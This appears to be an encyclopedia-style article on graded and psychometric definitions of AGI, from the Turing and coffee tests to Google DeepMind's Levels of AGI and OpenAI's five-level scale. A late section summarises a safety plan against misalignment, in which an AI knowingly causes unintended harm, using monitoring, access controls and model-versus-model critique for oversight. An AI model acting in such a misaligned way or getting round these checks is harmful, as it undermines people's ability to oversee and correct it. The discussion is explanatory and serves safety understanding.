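# Graded and psychometric definitions of artificial general intelligence

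## What a graded definition of AGI is and why single tests gave way to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, unlike one that does a single job such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term, in a 1997 paper on military technologies. He meant systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over wherever an operation needed human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001. Legg coined it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and the two popularised it among computer scientists, describing AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

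That description is not enough to judge a particular system. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models, such as GPT-4, already were AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) put the same generation of models on the first step of a scale that runs up to superintelligence. They agreed that breadth matters, but argued that a system's standard is too low if it can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably right.

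For most of the field's history, people tried to settle disagreements about machine intelligence with a single test that a machine would either pass or fail. A graded definition instead places every system on a scale, either a series of named levels or a numerical score, and applies the word "AGI" to some region of that scale. Even systems that nobody would call AGI get a position, so progress should be visible long before anything reaches the top. But people might then just argue about where on the scale AGI begins instead of whether a machine passed.

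### Three tests and what became of them

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. The test is attractive because a text conversation can cover almost any subject. Turing imagined questions about mathematics, chess and poetry, and such wide questioning would presumably expose any serious gap in a machine's abilities eventually.

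Language models now pass the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with students in San Diego and paid online participants. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. With only minimal instructions, it won 36%. In a further round of fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 with the same persona won 59%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won only 23% of the short games and 17% of the long ones, so the interrogators were not simply guessing.

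The interrogators' questions matter more for AGI than the win rates do. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the short games and tested a witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often cited a witness's writing style to justify their verdicts. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a well-informed model has to feign ignorance to do well. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems, and they doubt that any single test of intelligence could be decisive.

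The latest controlled result comes from Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less text for a model to learn from than English. Thirty-six judges questioned a person and the model with no time limit, in games of 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges correctly identified the person, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 exchanges where they gave that reason.

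The Finnish study's 36 games are weak evidence that the model and humans are indistinguishable, because the published mean and standard deviation imply a 95% interval that includes judges being right two times out of three. The American study is better evidence that models pass. The Finnish one is more useful for understanding what passing means, because the judges' mistaken beliefs about AI helped the model considerably. Segersven and Henttonen accordingly treat the game as a test of whether a machine can pass for a member of a particular social world, with a result that depends on the prompt and the judges as well as the model. Models have passed the oldest test of machine intelligence, but the result doesn't show whether they can plan a project or learn a new skill.

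The coffee test uses a physical task instead of a conversation. In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in a 2009 workshop on AGI turned this remark into a test procedure, which Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose owner has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and equipment, brew the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Most ten-year-olds could do this after about a week of practice in different homes.

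In Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the workshop participant gives an economic reason why making coffee would show generality. Engineers could hand-code most of the skills involved, but building a coffee machine into the robot would be far cheaper. The only affordable way to pass honestly is therefore to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn other household chores too. The argument fails if someone finds it worthwhile to train a machine heavily on kitchens and little else. Adams and colleagues themselves point out that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Even if the economics hold, the argument only supports generality across similar chores. A system with no body also fails the test however well it reasons, which is an odd result for anyone who, like Morris and colleagues,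 does not count physical skill as a requirement for AGI.

The coffee test also gives no credit for partial success. TechSpot has described Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, preparing an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. According to the Florida broadcaster WFTV, the harder challenge is for a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and finish a task after things there have changed. Memo's espresso is surely some progress, but a robot passes the coffee test only if it can do the whole job in a stranger's house.

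An obvious remedy is to use several tasks. The psychologist Gary Marcus tried this in 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. In an open letter, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
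- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain-language instructions;
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Two years later Marcus added that a single system had to manage them, since three specialist programs would not amount to general intelligence.

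Marcus's set of tasks is already partly a scale, with a count from zero to five and a cut-off at three, but the count is hard to interpret. Marcus ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need a high degree of expertise, yet each is worth one point. Two systems could both score three with only one task in common. The human standard also changes from task to task, since almost any adult can follow a film but very few could write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of the tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but they see no reason to think that passing them would be enough to show that it is.

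A list like this also depends heavily on who draws it up. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes one from 1970, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky and Marcus both chose five tasks, but their lists hardly overlap apart from reading literature.

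### "What tasks?" and "which people?"

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI or something close to it, including the Turing test and Marcus's tasks. They observed that the description popularised by Legg and Goertzel doesn't answer the questions "what tasks?" and "which people?" These questions are also a problem for most of the other definitions.

In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do most work of economic value better than humans. This partly specifies which abilities count, but it omits those with no clear market price, such as emotional intelligence. It also leaves open which humans the systems must outperform. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. This test defines the task clearly but reduces general intelligence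 to that one task.

The answer to the second question can change a result completely. A program that translates from Finnish into English about as well as a second-year student of the language would rank near the top of all the world's adults, because nearly all of them know no Finnish, but at the bottom among professional translators. Someone who reports only that the program beats most people is right, but leaves out the comparison with professionals, which is the one that matters.

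Researchers saw long before 2023 that progress towards AGI would be hard to grade. Adams and colleagues thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was "practically impossible" because human intelligence varies too much in its make-up. For general intelligence as a whole, they set a broad goal instead, a system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do. They still encouraged precise measures of specific capabilities, and they set out seven scenarios, including the coffee test, as milestones on a map of human development from birth to adulthood. In his 2014 survey *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel reviewed the competing definitions and metrics. He concluded that recognising a completed AGI may be relatively straightforward, by the Turing test or by a robot that graduates from university, but that measures of partial progress remained controversial.

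The first half of that judgement now looks wrong, since machines have passed the Turing test and people still argue about AGI. The second half still describes the problem facing anyone who builds a scale. Morris and colleagues chose to take on that problem. They wanted definitions to describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, and they modelled theirs on the numbered levels that engineers and regulators use for self-driving cars.

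### Borrowing from the measurement of people

Psychologists have been grading human abilities for more than a century, and the newer AI scales borrow heavily from that work. Adams and colleagues give a short history. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, *g*, behind a person's performance on all sorts of intellectual tasks. A year later Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale for French schoolchildren with norms for each age, so that a teacher could compare one child with others. Later psychologists came to doubt that one number was enough, because a person can be much better in one area than in another, and two people with the same overall result can have quite different strengths.

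An invented example shows how the main tools work. Five people and one machine take four tests, each marked out of 20. Two tests use words and two use shapes. The shape tests are mental rotation, where the test-taker has to recognise a rotated object, and paper folding, where they work out where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet is opened out.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Mental rotation | Paper folding | Average |
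|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 18 | 17 | 10 | 11 | 14.0 |
| Person B | 15 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Person C | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 9.0 |
| Person D | 9 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Person E | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Machine | 19 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 13.3 |

The four tests form a battery, a set of tests aimed at different abilities. The five people are the reference group, and their results are the human baseline. The machine's percentile on a test is the share of the reference group that it outperforms. It beats all five people on vocabulary and reading, so it scores 100% on both. It beats only Person C on each of the shape tests, so it scores 20% on those. These four separate percentiles are its cognitive profile. AI researchers call a profile this uneven "jagged".

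In the average column, the machine scores higher than three of the five people, so its percentile is 60. Someone who saw only that figure would think the machine was a slightly better than typical all-rounder. If the reference group had been only Persons A and B, the machine would score higher than neither of them, and the same answers would put it at a percentile of zero.

The evidence for treating the four tests as two abilities, one with words and one with shapes, is how people's scores vary together. Across the five people, vocabulary and reading scores correlate at 0.98, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relation. Mental rotation and paper folding correlate at 0.99. The correlations between a word test and a shape test are much weaker, from 0.16 to 0.49.

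Factor analysis turns such a pattern into a short list of abilities. The analyst assumes that each standardised score equals a hidden ability, or factor, multiplied by a number called the loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. If two tests share one factor and nothing else, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.99 for both vocabulary and reading would give the observed 0.98. The analyst looks for the smallest set of factors that reproduces the table of correlations reasonably well, which here would be two. Because the word and shape tests also correlate weakly with each other, the analyst might add a general factor above both, which is roughly Spearman's *g*. Real studies need hundreds of people or more, and their correlations are never this neat.

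Factor analysis can identify a cluster of tests, but a person has to decide what to call it. The calculation also leaves out the machine's scores, and the factors describe how people differ from one another. They therefore cannot by themselves show that a machine that is good at vocabulary will also be good at reading.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A paper-folding test may be a fair measure of spatial ability in people, but it could be measuring memory in a model whose training data included the questions and answers. Burnell and colleagues list such contamination among the main reasons to be unsure of a result, along with tasks that fail to isolate the ability being tested. The Turing test also has weak construct validity as a test of intelligence, since interrogators took a witness's ignorance as a sign that it was human.

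### The choices behind a scale

Anyone who grades AI systems this way has to make at least five choices, and the current scales reflect different choices.

Anyone writing a graded definition of AGI has to decide which abilities count. The AGI Score, which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025, takes its ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up largely by factor analysis. Burnell and colleagues also use ten, but they list attention and social cognition separately and leave out processing speed, arguing that it depends partly on hardware. OpenAI's reported five levels rank systems by the kind of work they can take on, rather than by a list of mental abilities.

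Google DeepMind's two proposals compare AI systems with different groups of people. At most of its levels, the 2023 Levels of AGI compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. The 2026 protocol from Burnell and colleagues uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The Finnish translation program would be compared with people who know Finnish under the first proposal, but mostly with people who don't under the second.

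The choice of tests also matters, as do the conditions under which people and machines take them, which can affect results as much as the model does. Changing the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test, and the prompt is only one part of the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In the 2026 protocol, Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. They favour testing the whole system, but acknowledge that this is awkward, comparing it to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

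A graded definition also has to specify whether and how to combine the results. The AGI Score adds its ten abilities together at 10% each, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, as it did in the machine's average above. The 2026 protocol keeps the scores separate, as a profile. The Levels of AGI fall between these two approaches, requiring a given standard on most tasks.

The last choice is the cut-off at which a system counts as AGI. People could agree on where a system stands on a scale and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. When Morris and colleagues placed other people's definitions on their Levels of AGI scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's fell at the first level, Legg's at the second and OpenAI's at the fourth. A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft uses a different measure, setting the cut-off at $100 billion in profits.

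## Placing a system on Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI grade a system on how well it does tasks compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Morris and colleagues posted the scale online in November 2023 and presented it at a machine-learning conference in July 2024. Their September 2025 revision keeps all six levels but renames one.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the earlier definitions they had reviewed, and argued that any definition of AGI should meet all of them:

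1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do.
2. Require both generality and performance. A system has to handle many kinds of task and handle them well.
3. Test cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, for example learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. A robot body makes a system more general, but AGI doesn't require one.
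4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do people's jobs qualifies even if the law or safety concerns keep it out of the workplace.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, a property known as ecological validity. This may mean giving up tests that are easy to mark automatically.
6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The principles about potential and ecological validity can lead to different ratings for the same system. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as Expert. They add that it may only be Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images. Judging it by potential gives the Expert rating, but they also recommend benchmarks that approximate how a system performs in use, and such a benchmark would presumably rate it Competent.

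### The grid

The rows of the grid are levels of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks. The examples below come from the paper, which describes the assignments as approximate.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
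| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2 | none yet |
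| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | a fully self-driving car, which would be at Level 4 or 5 | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none yet |

A system's full rating combines its row and column, as in "Expert Narrow AI" or "Competent AGI". AlphaFold is a Superhuman Narrow AI because it does only one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and does it better than the world's top scientists.

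A general system at Level 5 would be artificial superintelligence (ASI). Morris and colleagues suggest that it might do things that no person can do, such as communicating with animals. Percentiles are not very informative for such tasks, since any system that could do them would outperform everyone.

The grid compares even a superintelligence with individual people. *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), instead requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

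### Who counts as a skilled adult

At the Competent, Expert and Exceptional levels, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. Someone grading a system's English writing would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

As with the Finnish translation program, the choice of group can change the result completely, and a little algebra shows when it matters most. Suppose that a share *s* of all adults have a skill, and that a system beats everyone without the skill and a share *q* of the people with it. Its percentile among all adults is then

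(1 − *s*) + *s* × *q*.

If one adult in a hundred has the skill and the system beats a fifth of those who have it, it outperforms 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2, or 99.2%, of all adults. It is still only Emerging on the grid, because it is at the 20th percentile of adults with the skill. If 90% of adults had the skill, the same system would beat 28% of all adults, so the choice of comparison group would matter much less.

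The Emerging level is therefore very wide. It ranges from about the ability of an unskilled person up to that of the median skilled adult. A program that speaks a few phrases of Finnish and one that is nearly as good as the median Finnish speaker would both be Emerging at Finnish.

Raters can also easily slip from one reference group to another. Morris and colleagues justify DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that its images are better than most people can draw. That would be a good reason if the comparison were with all adults, but the Expert level requires a system to outperform 90% of the adults who can draw, which is much harder.

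*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more generally that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools. The skilled-adult rule partly answers this by naming a group for each task. But someone still has to decide how well a person must draw or speak Finnish to belong to the group, and that decision can change a system's level. The 2026 protocol from Burnell and colleagues avoids it by using one broad sample of adults for every task.

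### From test scores to a level

To place a system, an evaluator has to choose the tasks, measure skilled adults on them, find the system's percentile on each task, and convert each percentile into a level. The evaluator then uses a rule to combine these levels into an overall one.

Some published figures can be used to try the measuring and converting on real models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google's models with people on two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, marked out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

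Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20 on the mathematics contest. Humans averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. If human scores follow a normal curve, that is about the 98th percentile, which is the Expert level on the grid. On the puzzles, the model scored 41%, while humans averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. That puts the model 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, or at about the 15th percentile, which is no better than Emerging.

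The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 in mathematics and 75% on the puzzles. By the same calculation, it was at the 98.9th percentile in mathematics, which is Expert, and the 68th on the puzzles, which is Competent. It missed the Exceptional level in mathematics by just over a tenth of a point.

These ratings are rough. The mathematics contestants were talented teenagers rather than a sample of skilled adults, and the normal curve is a doubtful assumption for a test with a maximum score of 15. Morris, Altman and colleagues meant the figures only to illustrate their method and did not convert them into levels. Still, each model reaches different levels on the two tasks, so giving it an overall rating requires deciding how to combine them.

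### No task list and no pass mark

The Levels of AGI do not include a list of tasks for testing systems. Morris and colleagues explain that building a benchmark is too complex for one group and needs contributions from many organisations and disciplines. They say it should cover abilities including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn. They expect some tasks to be open-ended and to need human judgement, though these are harder to mark. Since nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do, they want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks remained "an active area of research".

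The scale doesn't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass. When Morris and colleagues introduce the grid, they require a system to meet a given standard on "most" tasks. When they discuss testing, they first say that a system that passes the majority of a benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. Later they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. They mention 90% as a possible rule but decline to adopt it.

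A hypothetical system tested on ten tasks reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six of them, the 60th on two and the 20th on two.

| Level | Tasks on which the system reaches it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 0 | 0% |
| Expert or higher | 6 | 60% |
| Competent or higher | 8 | 80% |
| Emerging or higher | 10 | 100% |

This system is Expert if it has to reach a level on 60% of tasks, Competent if the threshold is 80%, and Emerging if it is 100%. When the ten results are ranked from best to worst, the sixth-best determines the level under a 60% rule, the eighth-best under an 80% rule, and the worst under a 100% rule. Changing any other result affects the level only if it changes which result is in that position.

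The wording in "Levels of AGI" therefore allows two ratings for the invented system that are two levels apart. It would be Expert if a level requires success on "most" tasks, but Emerging under the 90% rule the paper gives as an example, because its ninth-best result is only at the 20th percentile.

Even with an agreed percentage, a system's level would depend on which tasks are tested. Suppose a test designer replaces one of the system's two weak tasks with three similar ones. The system has not changed, but it now reaches Expert on 6 of 12 tasks and Competent on 8 of 12. Under the 60% rule it drops from Expert to Competent, and under the 80% rule from Competent to Emerging.

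One way to remove the ambiguity is to base a system's level on its weakest results, as *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes. Its scale groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. A system's score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system reaches a level only if its scores meet that level's threshold in every family. However, a single badly designed test can keep a system from reaching a higher level.

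Morris and colleagues' paper on jaggedness also seems to favour a strict reading, because it describes a level of AGI as a floor of capability above which spikes rise. On this reading, the invented system would be Emerging because its floor is at the 20th percentile, even though it is excellent at more than half of the tasks. That rating is harder to reconcile with "most tasks" in the original scale than with "a very high percentage".

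A strict rule also requires more than an ordinary person can do. Suppose someone has all ten skills and, on each one, an independent 50% chance of being in the top half of skilled adults. Their chance of being in the top half on at least eight is 56/1,024, or about 5%, and on all ten it is about 0.1%. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figures would be higher, but a system that passed as Competent under an 80% rule would still be more consistently able than most people. Few adults even have all ten skills. Genewein and colleagues describe Competent AGI as roughly median human-level intelligence, which makes it sound easier to reach than it is.

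### Where the authors have placed language models

Morris and colleagues made their best-known placement in September 2023, when they rated ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and similar models as Emerging AGI overall. They judged the models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They relied on their own assessment because there was no benchmark to run. The following January, Morris (2024) added in a summary, *Levels of AGI*, that language models were Competent or even Expert at some narrow tasks.

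The grid lists language models both as Emerging AGI and, for the tasks they do well, as Competent Narrow AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI rather than at any level of AGI, but this omits the overall rating of Emerging AGI. To make such mixed ratings visible, Morris and colleagues suggest that developers list a model's level on different tasks in its model card, the document that describes the model to users.

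The 2023 placement is out of date. "Levels of AGI" gave mathematics as one example of a weak area, but AI has since produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Genewein and colleagues cite this result along with hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts.

"Levels of AGI" does not appear to have been updated with a new overall placement. Its September 2025 revision still dates the assessment to September 2023. The closest thing to an update comes from Genewein and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both co-wrote the original paper. They use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". This implies that they would still place current models below Competent AGI. They report no task-by-task comparison with skilled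 adults, so this placement is still a judgement, as it was in 2023. Without a list of tasks, it is hard to say what evidence would show that models had moved up a level.

Different scales can also use similar names. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester announces that "competent" AGI is here, but it uses its own four-stage scale, on which competent means working effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. On Google DeepMind's grid, a system limited to one domain would be narrow. In the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg also speaks of levels from "minimal" to "full" AGI, names that the grid doesn't use.

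### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, because a capable system doesn't have to work alone. They grade it by the role the AI plays in a task, and estimate how capable a system needs to be before it is likely to succeed in each role.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | typing in a text editor | not applicable |
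| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and hands over routine parts | checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | a person and the AI work as equals | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads while a person guides it or does parts of the task | advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
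| 5: Agent | the AI works fully autonomously | an autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

On the performance scale, "Expert" means reaching the 90th percentile, but on the autonomy scale it means that the AI leads the work.

A general system can often take on a role at a lower performance level than a narrow one. Morris and colleagues attribute this to general systems' uneven abilities, since an Emerging AGI may be Competent or Expert at the particular task for which someone wants advice. They also say that higher capability "unlocks" more autonomy but does not determine it, so people can give a very capable system a role with little autonomy. They associate each role with its own risks, such as people trusting the AI too much for Consultants and concentration of power for Agents.

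AI has begun working autonomously earlier than the table suggests. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Yet they don't consider current models general enough to be Competent AGI. Whether this work counts as Level 5 is debatable, because Morris and colleagues expect an Agent to act as people intend without constant oversight and to know when to consult them. But it is well beyond the Consultant role that they thought likely for an Emerging AGI. People may let a system do one kind of work alone if it is very good at that work, even if it is less capable at others.

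### The comparison with self-driving cars

The driving levels that inspired the scale come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. They run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Carmakers and regulators can use the numbers to discuss a car without explaining its technology, and Morris and colleagues wanted a similar shared vocabulary for AGI.

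The analogy with SAE's driving automation levels fits the autonomy levels much better than the performance grid. An SAE level describes how a car and its driver divide the work and under what conditions, but not how well the car drives, so a robotaxi can be Level 4 whether it drives well or badly. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the car to do, whereas a Competent or Expert rating is supposed to come from comparing the system with people.

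Driving is also a single activity, and people broadly agree on what a driver has to do, so choosing the tasks, the hardest part of grading AGI, is hardly a problem. "Levels of AGI" estimates that even a Level 5 car would be an Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI, so the entire driving scale fits inside the narrow column of its grid. The success of the driving levels is therefore weak evidence that a scale for general intelligence can be just as clear.

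The highest level of automation is not always the most desirable, though a ladder of levels can suggest that it is. Morris and colleagues give the example of driving. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may want an ordinary car for driving lessons and licence tests, for pleasure, or in weather that stops the sensors from working. They also cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that high automation can coexist with high human control. A single scale from "person drives" to "machine drives" cannot represent that combination. Morris and colleagues think their autonomy levels are compatible with Shneiderman's view because the levels describe styles of partnership, but they still number them from 0 to 5 in order of how much the AI does.

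### Planning for Exceptional AGI

Google DeepMind has used the scale to describe the systems that its safety work should prepare for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. It concentrates on misuse, where a person uses an AI to cause harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. To make the discussion concrete, it considers an Exceptional AGI, which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues thought "Exceptional" described this level better than "Virtuoso", and their name then replaced "Virtuoso" in the original scale.

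The choice of level affects the plan because people find it hard to supervise a system that is better than they are at the task, and an Exceptional AGI would be better than almost any supervisor. Shah and colleagues therefore don't rely on human overseers alone. They propose, for example, having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to help a human judge assess them. They also propose monitoring and access controls that should limit the damage if a model is still misaligned.

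They leave for future work any new risks that superintelligence might bring. They justify this by assuming that general capabilities won't jump suddenly if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, developers can prepare for the next few steps and extend the plan later. They don't assume progress will be slow in calendar time, since AI could speed up the research itself.

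But Exceptional AGI is only an illustration, and reaching it doesn't trigger any safety measure. Shah and colleagues say no single level can mark the point where the risks appear, because different harms depend on different capabilities. Google DeepMind instead tests models for specific dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each.

This is a more cautious use of the levels than Morris and colleagues had in mind in 2023. They hoped to link each level to particular risks, and suggested that job losses would become a concern at Expert AGI and the most extreme risks at Exceptional AGI and ASI. Such links are unreliable when a system is uneven, since a model could be Emerging overall and still hack well enough to be dangerous. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues recommend watching both the floor and the spikes. They argue that a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely,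 and that a complex attack usually takes several skills at once.

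## Placing a system on OpenAI's five-level scale

OpenAI's scale is much simpler than Google DeepMind's grid. It defines five kinds of AI system, without using percentiles or specifying how many tasks a system must master. OpenAI executives presented it to employees at a meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg first reported the scale two days later in *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), which TechCentral reprinted in full. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeated those definitions.

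| Level | Definition in OpenAI's document | Detail in Bloomberg's story |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | the kind of AI available in 2024 |
| 2: Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | systems that can take actions | can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | can come up with new innovations |
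| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | nothing further |

OpenAI has publicly confirmed the outline of the scale. A spokesperson told Bloomberg about the meeting, and chief executive Sam Altman listed the five names on stage at a developer conference in October 2024, adding "like, roughly", according to a transcript from the podcast Latent Space. The more specific criteria, doctorate-level problem solving and several days of acting on a user's behalf, are known from Bloomberg's reporting. These details matter because a definition that required only the ability to take actions would include a thermostat. The company told Bloomberg that the scale was a work in progress and that it would collect feedback from employees, investors and its board. It does not appear to have published a full specification since.

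### OpenAI's own placements

At the July 2024 meeting, executives said that OpenAI was on level 1 and about to reach level 2. In September, the company released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported that a few days later, on 18 September, Altman said o1 was taking OpenAI to the beginning of level 2. By the October conference, he thought o1 had "clearly" reached level 2. He praised its programming but cited no test result on either occasion.

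OpenAI's major announcements of 2026 don't use the scale's level numbers. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treated the remark as marketing, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold. The Chinese technology site TMTPost, in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, reported that an OpenAI executive considered the company 80% of the way to AGI. Nothing connects that percentage to the five-level scale, so it can't be read as four levels out of five.

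OpenAI made a more informative claim three days after the Astra launch, when its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had set this goal in October 2025, along with a target of March 2028 for a full AI researcher, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI did not say which of the five levels an intern belongs to, and the system has features of both an Agent, since it works for days, and an Innovator, since it helps with research.

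### A different measure at every level

A higher level on Google DeepMind's grid nearly always means a higher percentile, whereas each level of OpenAI's scale is based on a different criterion: using language at level 1, quality of reasoning at level 2, working independently for a long time at level 3, producing something new at level 4, and the size of the job at level 5. Morris and colleagues kept autonomy on a separate scale from capability, but OpenAI's scale places level 3, which is mostly about autonomy, among levels that are mostly about capability.

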